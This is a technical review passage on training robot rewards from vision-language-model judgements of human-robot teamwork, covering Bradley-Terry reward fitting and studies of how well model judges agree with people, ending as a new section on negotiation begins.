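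$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(R(i)-R(j)\big)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(i)-R(j))}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between two rewards into a probability. If the gap is 0, the judge is equally likely to choose either episode. A gap of 1 gives the episode with the higher reward a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. This is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

A *reward model* is a neural network like the one that Christiano and colleagues trained on people's choices, except that here it learns from the judge's verdicts. It assigns a number $r_\psi(s_t)$ to each step, and the episode's total is

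$$R(i)=\sum_t r_\psi(s_t^i).$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Training changes them to reduce the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal L(\psi)=-\sum_{(i,j)}\log\sigma\big(R(i)-R(j)\big),$$

where the sum covers all the comparisons and $i$ is the episode that the judge preferred in each. A comparison adds little to this loss if the network considered the judge's choice likely, and a lot if it considered the choice unlikely.

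A designer could ask a judge to compare three of the table-clearing episodes: the ordinary one, the one where the robot moves a clean bowl back and forth, and the one where the person keeps pulling her hand away from the robot's arm. The designer asks about each pair ten times, switching which episode comes first. The following answers are invented.

| Pair | Answers | Fitted gap in reward | Fitted probability |
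|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary against bowl | 7 to 3 | 0.84 | 70% |
| Bowl against pulled-back hand | 8 to 2 | 1.38 | 80% |
| Ordinary against pulled-back hand | 9 to 1 | 2.22 | 90% |

In the best fit, each episode's expected number of wins equals its actual number, which is 16 for the ordinary episode, 11 for the bowl and 3 for the pulled-back hand. With the reward for the pulled-back hand set to 0, the bowl gets 1.38 and the ordinary episode gets 2.22. The average loss per comparison is 0.69 when all three rewards are equal and 0.48 after fitting. The hand-written formula had ranked the bowl first and the other two equal.

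Only the differences between these rewards matter, because adding 5 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. The differences grow as the judge answers more consistently. If it had chosen the ordinary episode in all 20 of that episode's comparisons, there would be no best value for that episode's reward, since a larger one would always reduce the loss a little more. Engineers deal with this by penalising large rewards or stopping the training early. A vision-language model set to give its most probable answer will often give the same answer ten times out of ten, even when the two episodes are nearly equal, so its consistency is weak evidence of how much better one of them is.

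The method also assumes that a single scale can explain all the judge's answers. Suppose the judge compares three episodes and prefers ordinary to bowl, bowl to pulled-back hand, and pulled-back hand to ordinary, each by 7 to 3. Every episode then wins ten times, so the best fit gives all three the same reward and loses the judge's clear preference within each pair.

### Spreading a verdict over the episode

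A comparison constrains only the total for each episode, and many step rewards add up to the same total. In the example, the person pulls her hand back 12 times. The reward model could produce the gap of 2.22 between that episode and the ordinary one by subtracting 0.185 each time. It could also subtract 2.22 once, at the last frame, or respond to an irrelevant difference between the videos, such as the colour of the tablecloth. More episodes help separate these explanations. If teams with three withdrawals lose comparisons less often than teams with twelve, and the tablecloth varies independently, a penalty for each withdrawal fits best.

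Some norms cannot be expressed as a sum over separate moments at all. Suppose the partners take turns, and the reward model sees one frame at a time. It gives $x$ for each second in which the robot works and $y$ for each second in which the person works. If the robot works for a share $\alpha$ of the $T$ seconds, the total is

$$R=T\,[\alpha x+(1-\alpha)y].$$

This is a straight line in $\alpha$, so it is highest when one partner does everything, unless $x=y$, when the division of work makes no difference. No values of $x$ and $y$ make an even split the best outcome. Like a hand-written reward, the model needs a record of who has done what, such as a running tally or the video so far.

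Episodes of different length cause another difficulty. If the judge always sees the same number of frames, adding a constant to the reward for every frame changes none of the comparisons, so the network might learn values around 0.3 per frame or around −0.3. If the robot later receives a reward of about 0.3 every second, it earns more for clearing the table in 90 seconds (27) than in 60 (18).

One remedy is to have the reward model score the video so far and to reward the robot only for changes in that score. If $F(t)$ is the score after $t$ seconds, the reward for that second is $r_t=F(t)-F(t-1)$. Without discounting, the rewards add up to $F(T)-F(0)$ for an episode of any length $T$. If the score falls when the robot's partner pulls back, the robot also loses reward in that second. But a reward model trained only on complete episodes may score unfinished ones inaccurately, so the score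 may not fall at that point.

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes how to train the policy directly on a vision-language model's preferences, without a reward model. Skipping the reward model removes one source of error, but it also leaves the designer without a separate function to test on new episodes before a robot learns from it.

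### What still frames leave out

Keyframes make it cheaper to query a judge, but they remove much of the timing that fluency depends on. Current reward models for robots also use few frames. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), a general reward model for robot tasks, reduces every video to eight frames so that the model cannot judge a video's quality by its length. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) takes 11 frames from each training episode, at the start and after each tenth of its duration, which puts long and short episodes on the same scale.

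In a 60-second episode, 11 evenly spaced frames are six seconds apart and eight are about 8.6 seconds apart. If someone pulls her hand back for a second, the movement has about a one-in-six chance of appearing in one of the 11 frames. If she does it 12 times, about two frames will show it on average, and each will show only a hand in the air, which could just as well be reaching forward. The ordinary episode has two three-second handover delays, and each would appear in at most one frame. If a second team did everything in the same order at half the speed, its frames would look the same.

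Zhao and colleagues do not explain how they would choose their keyframes. Picking the moments when something changes, such as when an object passes from one partner to the other, would capture handovers well but would tend to skip waiting, because very little changes on the table while somebody waits.

More frames around each handover and a clock printed on every image would help the judge. A designer could also supply the measured idle times and delays as text, so that the judge would not have to estimate seconds from pictures and could mainly assess whether the partner was resting or stuck. Someone would still have to define idleness for the sensor, but that definition alone would no longer determine the reward.

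### One reward or one for each norm

Zhao and colleagues ask for an overall ranking and for ratings on four separate qualities. A designer could fit one reward to the overall rankings. Alternatively, she could ask for a comparison on each norm, fit a reward $R_k$ to each set of answers, and combine them:

$$R=\sum_k w_k R_k.$$

With an overall comparison, she doesn't have to choose the weights $w_k$, because the judge weighs the norms against each other, but she can't see how it does so. A judge may disregard a close pass by the gripper when the team finishes quickly, and the reward will then allow the same trade-off. With separate rewards, she can check the safety judgements on their own, set a minimum for safety, or change the weight on equitability for someone who wants to do more of the work herself. Separate rewards require four comparisons per pair instead of one.

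The separate rewards are also hard to add up. Suppose the judge picks one episode as more efficient in 95% of its answers and the other as safer in 70%. The formula turns these into reward gaps of 2.94 for efficiency and 0.85 for safety. With equal weights, efficiency counts about three and a half times as much as safety in this pair. The efficiency gap may be larger because finishing times are easier to compare in the frames than safety is, and that doesn't reflect how much a person cares about either.

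Wu and colleagues train three versions of a vision-language model. One compares the current frame with an earlier one, another estimates progress, and a third detects whether the task is complete. They do not assume that the three outputs share a scale, so each training run in their main experiments uses only one of them as its reward.

A judge that rates a team highly overall may also rate it highly on every specific question, even when the questions are asked separately. Before fitting four rewards, a designer can check how often the four sets of answers rank two episodes differently. If they rarely do, the four sets contain nearly the same information.

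### Rewards for robots that work alone

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a complete pipeline from a model's comparisons to a trained policy. They tested it on seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, folding a cloth and moving a glass of water without spilling. For each task, the designer writes only a short description of the goal.

The robot starts by acting randomly while the program stores images of the scene. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of images and prompts a vision-language model to describe how well each one meets the goal. The model is then prompted to turn its analysis into a label of "first", "second" or "no difference". The program discards pairs labelled "no difference" and trains a reward model on the rest with the Bradley-Terry formula. It then recalculates the reward for everything the robot has done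 so far, trains the policy further and collects new images. Wang, Sun and colleagues compared this two-step prompting with requesting a label straight away on four tasks, and it led to better policies on three of them.

The judge compares single images, so each "episode" in the formula has only one step, and the verdict does not have to be spread over several steps. This works for a drawer because one picture shows how far it is open, but one picture of a person with empty hands does not show how long she has been waiting.

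On all seven tasks, the resulting policies did better than those trained on other rewards that need only images and a description of the goal. On every task except folding the cloth, they also matched or beat policies trained on comparisons from the benchmark's own reward function. They beat those policies on one task, sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang, Sun and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark also rewards grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require.

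They also tried having the same model score each image between 0 and 1, but comparisons led to better policies on every task. On the drawer task, the reward learned from scores stayed at zero throughout a successful demonstration, probably because most of the scores had been 0. When comparing two images, the model can still detect that the drawer is slightly further open in one, although its comparisons were generally less accurate when the images showed similar progress. The models used, Gemini-Pro and GPT-4V, were early vision-language models, so the exact error rates are out of date.

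These tasks are far from teamwork. On the three tasks with a robot arm and a rigid object, Wang, Sun and colleagues made the robot invisible in the images so that the model would concentrate on the object. If the robot were working with a human partner, the model would then see only one of the two teammates.

Liang and colleagues do not rely on verdicts from an off-the-shelf model. They retrain a vision-language model with four billion parameters on more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including failed attempts. For a successful demonstration, the target at frame $t$ of $T$ is a progress of $t/T$, so halfway through the video the correct answer is 0.5. For failures, progress is hard to define, and the model learns from comparisons instead. The training loss adds the two parts together with a third for recognising success:

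$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}+\mathcal L_{\text{prog}}+\mathcal L_{\text{succ}}.$$

The program builds the comparisons without hand labelling. It pairs a success with a failure at the same task, a video of the requested task with one of a different task, or a normal video with a copy that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

Liang and colleagues trained with and without comparisons, and found that comparisons helped even when the model had seen no failed attempts. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the final rewards ordered failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new recordings from three institutions. Tau runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.31 with progress targets alone, 0.54 with comparisons added, and 0.64 when the comparisons also included failed attempts.

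The reward also worked on a real robot arm, raising its success rate on one task from 20% to 85% in up to 45 minutes of practice, during which people only had to reset the scene. The success rate reached 55% with RoboReward, a model that scores videos from 1 to 5. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between the two models is six successes. RoboReward often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object.

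None of this training would teach the model to score a considerate partner higher. The ordinary episode and the one with the pulled-back hand both end with a clear table after 60 seconds, so as demonstrations they would get identical progress targets. The automatic comparisons would not rank one above the other either, because both are successes at the same task. To teach teamwork, the pairs would have to include two successful episodes that differ in how the partners worked, and a person or a judge would have to label them. The recordings that Zhao and colleagues planned would have provided such pairs.

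### When scores and comparisons disagree

Asking a model only for scores would be simpler, because $n$ episodes need only $n$ scores and a score can serve directly as a reward. But a model's scores often contradict its own comparisons. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini label robot videos with both scores and comparisons. The labels covered progress on a task and the quality of answers to questions about a video. In 20.15% of the pairs that had both scores and a comparison, the winner of the comparison had the lower score.

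The method treats the comparisons as correct and changes the scores as little as possible to fit them. Suppose videos 1 to 4 have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the comparisons rank them, from worst to best, as video 2, video 4, video 1 and video 3. In that order the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, and rounds up to 3. The corrected scores are 1, 3, 3 and 5.

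This removes every reversal from the training labels, although partly by creating ties. For example, videos 1 and 4 now have the same score, even though the judge preferred video 1. Wang, Zhan and colleagues prove that the correction, before rounding, never moves the scores further from the true ones overall, as long as the comparisons match the true order. If the judge consistently prefers the wrong episode, the method will carry that error into the scores. The comparisons must also contain no cycles. Fewer than 1% of groups contained one, and experts relabelled those, but no group had more than three items, so there were few ways for a cycle to form.

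A model trained on the corrected labels gave scores and comparisons that agreed in 71.9% of cases, compared with 64.8% for the same model trained on the raw labels and 68.1% for GPT-5-mini. Although the corrected labels were consistent, the scores and comparisons of the model trained on them still disagreed in more than a quarter of cases. The combined measure of accuracy for scores and comparisons rose only from 77.1 to 78.0 out of 100.

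Some evidence suggests that a model's comparisons are more reliable than its scores. Wang, Zhan and colleagues measured how closely the model's judgements followed human ratings on 1,000 test cases. The rank correlation was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.42 for scores, and every other model they tested also did better with comparisons. This agrees with Wang, Sun and colleagues' results in simulation, though neither group tested judgements of teamwork.

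Wu and colleagues found the opposite order when they used the outputs directly as rewards to improve robot policies in simulation. All three of their rewards helped, but estimates of progress helped more than comparisons with an earlier frame. Their comparison reward is only +1 or −1, so a large step towards the goal gets the same reward as a small one. A reward model fitted to many comparisons can recover some of that difference in size, which is a reason to fit one instead of using each comparison as the reward.

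Zhao and colleagues would collect both overall comparisons and ratings on four norms, so they should expect conflicts, some of them legitimate. A team can win the overall comparison despite a lower safety rating because it was better on the other three norms. The answers clearly contradict each other only if the losing team has the higher rating on all four. To detect smaller errors, the researchers would also have to ask for a comparison on each norm and check it against the ratings for that norm.

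## Do foundation models judge interactions as people do?

A reward model trained on a foundation model's judgements also learns its mistakes, so the method works only if those judgements agree with people's. Suppose a robot reaches across a person to get a glass while she is stacking plates, and she stops until the arm has gone. To judge this as a person would, a model has to identify the arm as the reason she stopped, take into account that people dislike being blocked, and judge how much the interruption matters if the team finished early. Most published tests measure a mixture of these abilities.

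### GPT-4 on text and on video

In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) reran three user studies with language models in place of the original 186, 126 and 239 participants.

One study compared models' judgements with those of people who had watched 16 videos in which, for example, a robot knocked something over or could not do what a user asked. The people rated from 1 to 5 whether the robot should then apologise, explain why it had acted as it did, state what was happening, announce its next action, ask for help or continue without comment. The models answered the same questions from a written description of each video. GPT-4's answers had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's, where 1 would mean the same order, while GPT-3.5's had only 0.54. GPT-4's correlation was 0.83 for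 ratings of how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were, and still 0.81 after the researchers reworded descriptions that it might have memorised.

GPT-4 did much worse at predicting how people's opinions change when a robot does something instead of a person. The correlation between its predicted changes and people's was 0.64 for how intentional the behaviour seemed, 0.20 for desirability and 0.03 for surprise, because it tended to give the same score whether a person or a robot acted. Zhao and colleagues plan to film pairs of people as well as people with robots, so a model that scores both alike could judge the robot by standards that people apply only to each other.

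For the video test, Wachowiak and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4 with vision one frame every three seconds, about eight frames per video, and a transcript of the speech. It described only half of the 16 situations correctly, and the correlation between its answers and people's on the communication questions fell to 0.57. It mistook a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp, and it missed that a robot had forced people to step out of its way. When a robot moved its arm or navigated inefficiently, the model's descriptions included the eventual success but not the inefficiency.

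The last mistake is the most serious for fluency. Two teams can both clear a table while one wastes half its movements, and a model that judges only whether the table was cleared will rate them equally. The low frame rate is part of the problem, but the researchers had checked that a person could still understand every situation from the frames. The written test could not reveal this weakness, because a person had already noted in one of its descriptions that the robot was slow and made unnecessary movements.

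That version of GPT-4 dates from February 2024, so its scores say little about current models.

### How well people agree with one another

A foundation-model judge cannot agree with everyone, because people disagree with one another. Even the two researchers who rated the simulated humanoids agreed only loosely on whether the movement looked natural. Any measure of how well a judge agrees with people should therefore be reported alongside how well people agree with one another, measured in the same way.

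If four out of five people prefer the same episode in every pair, two people picked at random agree on $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of pairs, while a typical person agrees with the majority on 80%. A judge that sides with the majority on 75% of pairs is therefore worse than a typical person, though it looks better than people if compared with the 68%. A fair test leaves one person out and measures how often that person and the judge each agree with the majority of the others.

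The same problem exists for ratings. In *Multimodal Rapport Estimation in Real-World HRI*, Sakuramoto, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) studied rapport, the quality of the relationship that forms during an interaction. They put a 30-centimetre talking robot, controlled by a hidden operator, near the entrance of a Japanese drugstore, where customers could walk up to it and leave as they pleased. Three people used eight questions to rate the rapport of 97 customers with the robot, across 62 sessions averaging 54 seconds. Three models answered the same questions from a transcript. The correlation between a model's ratings and the average of the three people's ratings was 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.64 for GPT-5.4 and 0.62 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

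Sakuramoto and colleagues give a reliability of 0.85 for the human ratings, which makes the models look far behind. But this figure describes the average of three raters, which is steadier than any one of them. A standard formula gives the reliability of a single rater, $\rho_1$, from that of the average, $\rho_3$, and from the two follows the correlation to expect between a fourth person and the average of the first three:

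$$\rho_1=\frac{\rho_3}{3-2\rho_3}=\frac{0.85}{1.30}\approx 0.65,\qquad \sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_3}\approx 0.74.$$

This assumes that the fourth person is as careful as the others and makes mistakes independently of them. By that standard, the models come fairly close to an extra human rater. With only 97 customers, Gemini's true correlation could be anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.76, so we can't tell from these data whether it falls short.

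These raters were onlookers, and the study did not ask the customers whether they felt the rapport that the raters saw.

### Seeing what happened

*Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test of vision. A researcher sat in a university café and secretly steered a robotic rubbish bin on wheels towards people, whether or not they seemed to want it. The bin made 106 approaches over five days. The team used 76 of them to develop a system that would decide automatically when to approach someone, and replayed the other 30 to test it.

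In this system, a small detector flags moments when someone glances at the robot, or when the robot comes within 1.2 metres of someone who hasn't glanced at it. Gemini 2.5 Flash then gets a few seconds of video with a box around that person. It logs what the person does and chooses whether the robot should approach, leave or keep probing.

Of the 108 usable clips with a glance, the log was correct in 65 (60%) and the chosen action in 79 or 80, depending on the prompting method. So in at least 14 clips, the model chose a suitable action from a faulty account of what had happened. That may be good enough for a bin, because it can try again and people who don't want it tend to repeat the signal. It is more worrying when the model is used as a judge, because a reward model can learn the wrong lesson from a correct verdict reached for a false reason.

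One expert, who had also helped to label the original recordings, marked all these answers. Reading a plausible explanation first may make someone more likely to accept the action, so 73% or 74% could be too high. Two annotators had agreed well (a kappa of 0.81) on when the robot had seen enough to decide, but that figure does not measure agreement on which action to take.

Bu and colleagues' system produced five independent analyses of each clip, and the robot kept probing if they conflicted too much. With one prompting method this happened 22 times, and the expert considered probing appropriate in ten of those cases. A designer could similarly drop pairs on which the judge's answers vary, although the café result suggests that variation is only a rough guide to where the model is wrong.

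There is little evidence on whether foundation models judge physical teamwork from visual input as people do. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026), 60 people described the emotions they saw in 36 videos of handovers between a person and a robot. A vision-language model's descriptions were closer to theirs than the labels from an older type of image classifier, but this doesn't establish how close the model comes to another human observer. Contact is also hard for models to recognise. In *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored at most 57.3% on one of the two tasks.

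### What people keep to themselves

Recordings miss some of what matters to a person. *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 25 older adults who had each talked with a robot for about seven minutes. Five models (GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) each filled in a questionnaire about every conversation five times, rating statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me" from the robot's point of view. The researchers compared the resulting 625 evaluations with the participants' self-reports.

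The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.72 for enjoyment, from 0.34 to 0.67 for interest and from 0.18 to 0.65 for satisfaction, and the more capable models generally did better. For comfort, the correlations were negative for all five models, ranging from −0.67 to −0.44. The participants whom the models rated as most at ease tended to be those who had found the conversation strangest. Seven people reported that it was both very enjoyable and very strange, and every model rated all seven as comfortable. Lockwood and colleagues explain that enjoyment shows in what people say, whereas someone who finds a robot strange may express it as curiosity or not at all.

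This result needs some caution because it depends on a single statement, "it felt strange talking to the robot", whose scores the researchers reversed to measure comfort. A mistake in the scale's direction would also produce negative correlations. The researchers defend the result by citing artificial conversations in which the strangeness ratings were exactly opposite to how friendly the conversation was. But a friendly conversation should feel less strange than a hostile one, so this is reassuring only if those scores had also been reversed.

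A small live trial gives some support that does not depend on correlations. Four members of the laboratory talked with a robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. Afterwards, two of them rated the strangeness at 5, the maximum, while the robot rated it at 1 both times. Both people had been discussing souls and consciousness with the robot.

Nobody asked other people to guess the participants' feelings from the same transcripts. They might have failed too, in which case the problem lies more in the transcripts than in the model. If a person at the laundry table silently put up with an irritating robot, any onlooker would struggle to tell that they were irritated.

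Friendly wording may also explain much of the agreement on enjoyment. Lockwood and colleagues ran a simple program that scores text by its positive and negative words. Its scores correlated with people's enjoyment at 0.67 and their satisfaction at 0.56, not far below the best models. A model judging two partners who clear a table almost in silence would not have this cue.

The models gave very consistent ratings when asked the same question repeatedly, and the Claude models' ratings were almost identical. Repeating a question is therefore a poor way to check whether the answer is right.

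### Knowing a norm and noticing that it applies

Models predict ordinary social norms very well from written descriptions. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5's predictions accounted for 89% of the variation in Americans' average ratings of everyday behaviour, and GPT-5's for 91%. Nearly every individual did worse at estimating the average. This is the right kind of human comparison, though the task suits a model that has learned from many people's writing, since one person's guess is influenced by her own opinion.

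A foundation model that can state a norm may still plan actions that break it. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026; this is Shiyun Zhao, not the Michelle Zhao of the 2024 proposal) presents 550 simulated scenes in which a robot can reach an everyday goal either acceptably or by breaking an unstated norm. For example, it might fetch an object by asking the owner for it or by taking it without asking. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each received a first-person image, the goal and a list of possible actions, and had to plan what the robot would do.

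They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and kept the norm in 24.7%. In the scenes about washing used dishes and returning shared objects, they never kept it. Hinting at the general type of norm raised the overall figure to 43.9%, and stating the rule raised it to 63.8%. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help.

| What Gemini 3 Pro received in addition | Goal reached | Norm kept |
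|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 83.6% | 24.5% |
| The general type of norm | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A description of the relevant facts in the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| The rule for this scene | 74.9% | 70.4% |

Describing the facts without stating a norm helped almost as much as stating the rule. Gemini evidently knew the norm but had failed to pick out the details that made it relevant. But the person who chose which facts to describe had already decided what mattered, and so gave away part of the answer.

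Judging is easier than planning in that the model gets a direct question about the norm and is shown what happened next, such as a person stepping back. The percentages for planning therefore don't apply to judging. They do suggest asking a judge specific questions, such as whether either partner had to wait for the other to move out of the way, as well as which team worked together better.

### Weighing one norm against another

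*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when norms conflict, using 1,853 questions about short first-person videos. For each question, the model chooses the most appropriate of five actions and then the best of five justifications. In one video, a hiking companion is stuck in the mud. Helping is cooperative, but stepping into the mud may leave two people stuck, so the best answer is to get to dry ground first.

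Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, getting both choices right in 53.7% of cases. People got both right in 92.4%, and always picking the same option would have scored 25.3%. The gap between Gemini and people probably exaggerates how differently they judge interactions, because the benchmark favours questions with a clear human answer. Two people checked the answer to every question, and the researchers settled any disagreements. The researchers also removed questions that language models could answer without the video.

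Rezaei and colleagues read the models' written reasoning on 100 tasks and attributed over 70% of the errors to reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. Zhao, Song and colleagues found that describing the scene helped their planner most, which seems to suggest that perception was the main problem. The two findings are compatible if the models recognise objects but miss their social significance, which Rezaei's group would call a failure to reason about norms and Zhao and Song's group would call a failure to identify the relevant evidence.

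Among better performers, a larger share of errors also came from putting the wrong norm first. This share was smallest for GPT-4o, larger for Gemini and largest for people. As models get better at seeing and at knowing the rules, more of their remaining disagreement with people should be about which norm comes first, a judgement on which people are also less reliable.

A reward function has to specify how much more one norm matters than another, but a multiple-choice answer shows only which norm was given priority. None of these studies varied the size of a breach, such as how close a robot passes to someone's hand, against the size of a benefit, such as the seconds saved.

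### Ratings that run too high

Models often rate interactions more favourably than people do. When asked whether a robot should state what was happening or announce its next action, GPT-4 gave ratings that were on average 1.8 points above people's on the five-point scale. It also rated robot behaviour as more desirable, by 1.3 points on a scale from −5 to 5, in cases where people had mixed feelings. In the conversations that Lockwood and colleagues studied, the five models overrated comfort by an average of 0.92 points out of 5. All of them also overrated satisfaction and interest, though the two Claude models did so by less than half a point. They rated enjoyment the same as people did or lower.

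Correlations conceal this bias because they ignore a constant difference. Sakuramoto and colleagues therefore also report the concordance correlation, which for two sets of ratings $x$ and $y$ is

$$\rho_c=\frac{2\,\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+(\bar x-\bar y)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance, $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ are the variances, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means. If a judge's ratings are always exactly one point above people's, and people's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, its ordinary correlation is 1 but its concordance is only $1.28/2.28\approx0.56$. When Gemini 2.5 Flash received the drugstore audio and video as well as the transcript, its correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.63 while its concordance rose from 0.58 to 0.62. The recordings helped it use the scale as people do but did not improve its ordering of the customers.

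A constant bias in the judge's scores does not affect a reward fitted to comparisons, because only the differences between episodes matter. Bias becomes a problem when it raises the scores of bad episodes more than those of good ones, which shrinks the differences. For example, if people give two episodes 4.5 and 2, and the judge gives them 5 and 4, the gap falls from 2.5 to 1. GPT-4 gave a 4 to many situations that people had rated between 1 and 3, which leaves little room to score better situations higher. Lockwood and colleagues also found that models' ratings varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.72 compared with 1.12.

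Asking the model to compare two teams avoids squeezing scores into a narrow range, but if it detects no fault in either team, it may still choose between them for a trivial reason. A further problem is how a robot trained on these judgements will respond to the model's leniency.

### Fluency and equitability

A brief search found no studies that test models directly on fluency or equitability in physical work with a robot. The nearest evidence on fluency comes from the drugstore study. Half of its rapport questions concern connection, such as warmth, and half concern coordination, which includes how attentive the two sides are to each other. Working from transcripts, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a concordance with people of 0.61 on connection but only 0.47 on coordination.

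A transcript omits pauses, glances and movement, so weaker results on coordination are unsurprising. Sakuramoto and colleagues could recover some of this missing information by averaging Gemini's ratings with those of a separate video model they had trained on human ratings. This raised the correlation with people's overall rapport scores from 0.67 to 0.71. But the conversations lasted under a minute and involved no handovers or shared work. On the first-person videos of Rezaei and colleagues, models did comparatively well on coordination and safety and poorly on communication and legibility. However, the questions asked what someone should do next, not how well two partners had coordinated their actions.

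The closest match for equitability is *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which audits how closely language models' judgements of fairness in dividing resources follow those of people who faced the same cases. Divisions of goods are simpler to judge than divisions of work, because the judge doesn't have to work out from a video who got what. The audit also cites experiments in which people generally preferred strict standards of fairness to looser ones but often struggled to tell them apart. People may be just as unsure about how to divide the laundry fairly, so a researcher would have to measure human agreement on equitability separately rather than reuse a figure from another norm.

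The user study that Zhao and colleagues planned would test both norms directly. But in ordinary recordings the more fluent team often finishes sooner, so a judge that compared only finishing times could agree with people most of the time. The study would therefore need many pairs in which both teams take equally long.

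## What has happened when agents were trained on such judgements?

A foundation model whose judgements match people's on a fixed set of recordings may still train an agent poorly, because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns and the model then has to assess episodes unlike those it was tested on. Researchers have trained agents on foundation models' judgements since at least 2023. Most of these agents worked alone or with simulated partners, and few of the experiments measured anything beyond success at the task.

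### A yes or no from GPT-3

*Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of using a language model's answers as the reward and tested it on social objectives. It gives the example of people who want a software agent to negotiate their salaries. One person may want a stubborn negotiator and another a versatile one, but neither would know how to write "versatile" as a formula.

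In their method, the user describes the behaviour she wants once, before training. After each episode, a program builds a prompt for GPT-3 from four pieces of text: a description of the task ($\rho_1$), the user's examples or description ($\rho_2$), an account of what happened in the episode ($\rho_3$), and a question asking whether the behaviour fits what she wanted ($\rho_4$). Another program, $g$, converts the answer to a number:

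$$r=g\big(\mathrm{LLM}(\rho_1,\rho_2,\rho_3,\rho_4)\big)\in\{0,1\}.$$

"Yes" gives a reward of 1 and "no" gives 0. This avoids the difficulties of fitting a reward to comparisons, but the reward doesn't distinguish better acceptable episodes from worse ones.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of game. To check the results, they wrote an exact definition of each objective, which they didn't show to GPT-3. Labelling accuracy is how often GPT-3's answers matched the definition, and agent accuracy is how often the trained agent's behaviour matched it. When the user gave examples, the baseline was a small neural network trained on the same examples. The user gave no examples in the matrix games, so the baseline there was GPT-3 with no objective in its prompt.

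| Game | Labelling: GPT-3 | Labelling: baseline | Agent: GPT-3's reward | Agent: baseline's reward | Agent: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Matrix games | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Negotiation | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money. Both players receive their shares if the other player accepts, and nothing otherwise. The agent had to learn which offers its user would refuse. Some simulated users refused any offer below 30% or 60% of the money, others refused unfair offers below $10 or $100, and one refused everything except an equal split.

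With ten labelled examples, the small network did about as well as GPT-3. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, but the network, which could not read the explanation, did worse. Removing the explanation cut GPT-3's accuracy by about 32 percentage points. Both methods learned the equal-split rule perfectly. This rule is the closest to equitability, but it only requires checking whether two amounts match, not working out from a video how much each participant had done.

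### Fairness in four outcomes

The matrix games were Chicken, Stag Hunt, Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each game, two players each choose between two actions, so there are four joint outcomes. Kwon and colleagues asked GPT-3 which outcomes met one of four objectives: the highest total reward, equal rewards, Rawlsian fairness (the worst-off player gets as much as possible) or Pareto-optimality (neither player could get more without the other getting less).

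Their version of Chicken shows how these objectives differ. The possible rewards for the two players are 2 and 2, 1 and 3, 3 and 1, or 0 and 0. The first three outcomes have the highest total and are Pareto-optimal. Only 2 and 2 is fair in Rawls's sense, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1 or 0. Both the first and last outcomes satisfy equality.

An agent trained only for equality therefore has no reason to avoid leaving both players with nothing. At the laundry table, the same reward would be satisfied if neither partner folded anything, so a reward for equitability needs to be combined with a reward for finishing the work.

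GPT-3 defined three of the objectives correctly. Its definition of Rawlsian fairness was only partly right, because it described what a player can secure against an opponent who is maximising her own reward. Even when its definition was correct, GPT-3 sometimes misapplied it to the four outcomes. An answer that included any wrong outcome scored 0, which helps explain the low labelling accuracy of 0.61. The agents did better because they needed to find only one correct outcome. They were always right for total reward and equality, and right in 75% of cases for the other two objectives.

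Kwon and colleagues also scrambled the games by changing which rewards belonged to which actions. Naming the objective raised labelling accuracy by 48 percentage points in the usual games but by only 36 in the scrambled ones. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard games in its training data. A foundation model that judges teamwork could have a similar weakness if it recognises a familiar kitchen scene and relies on what usually happens there.

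In these games, the agent had no partner and decided both players' actions by choosing one of the four joint outcomes. GPT-3 wasn't queried during training, because the researchers had already collected its answers and interpreted them by hand.

### Learning a style of negotiation

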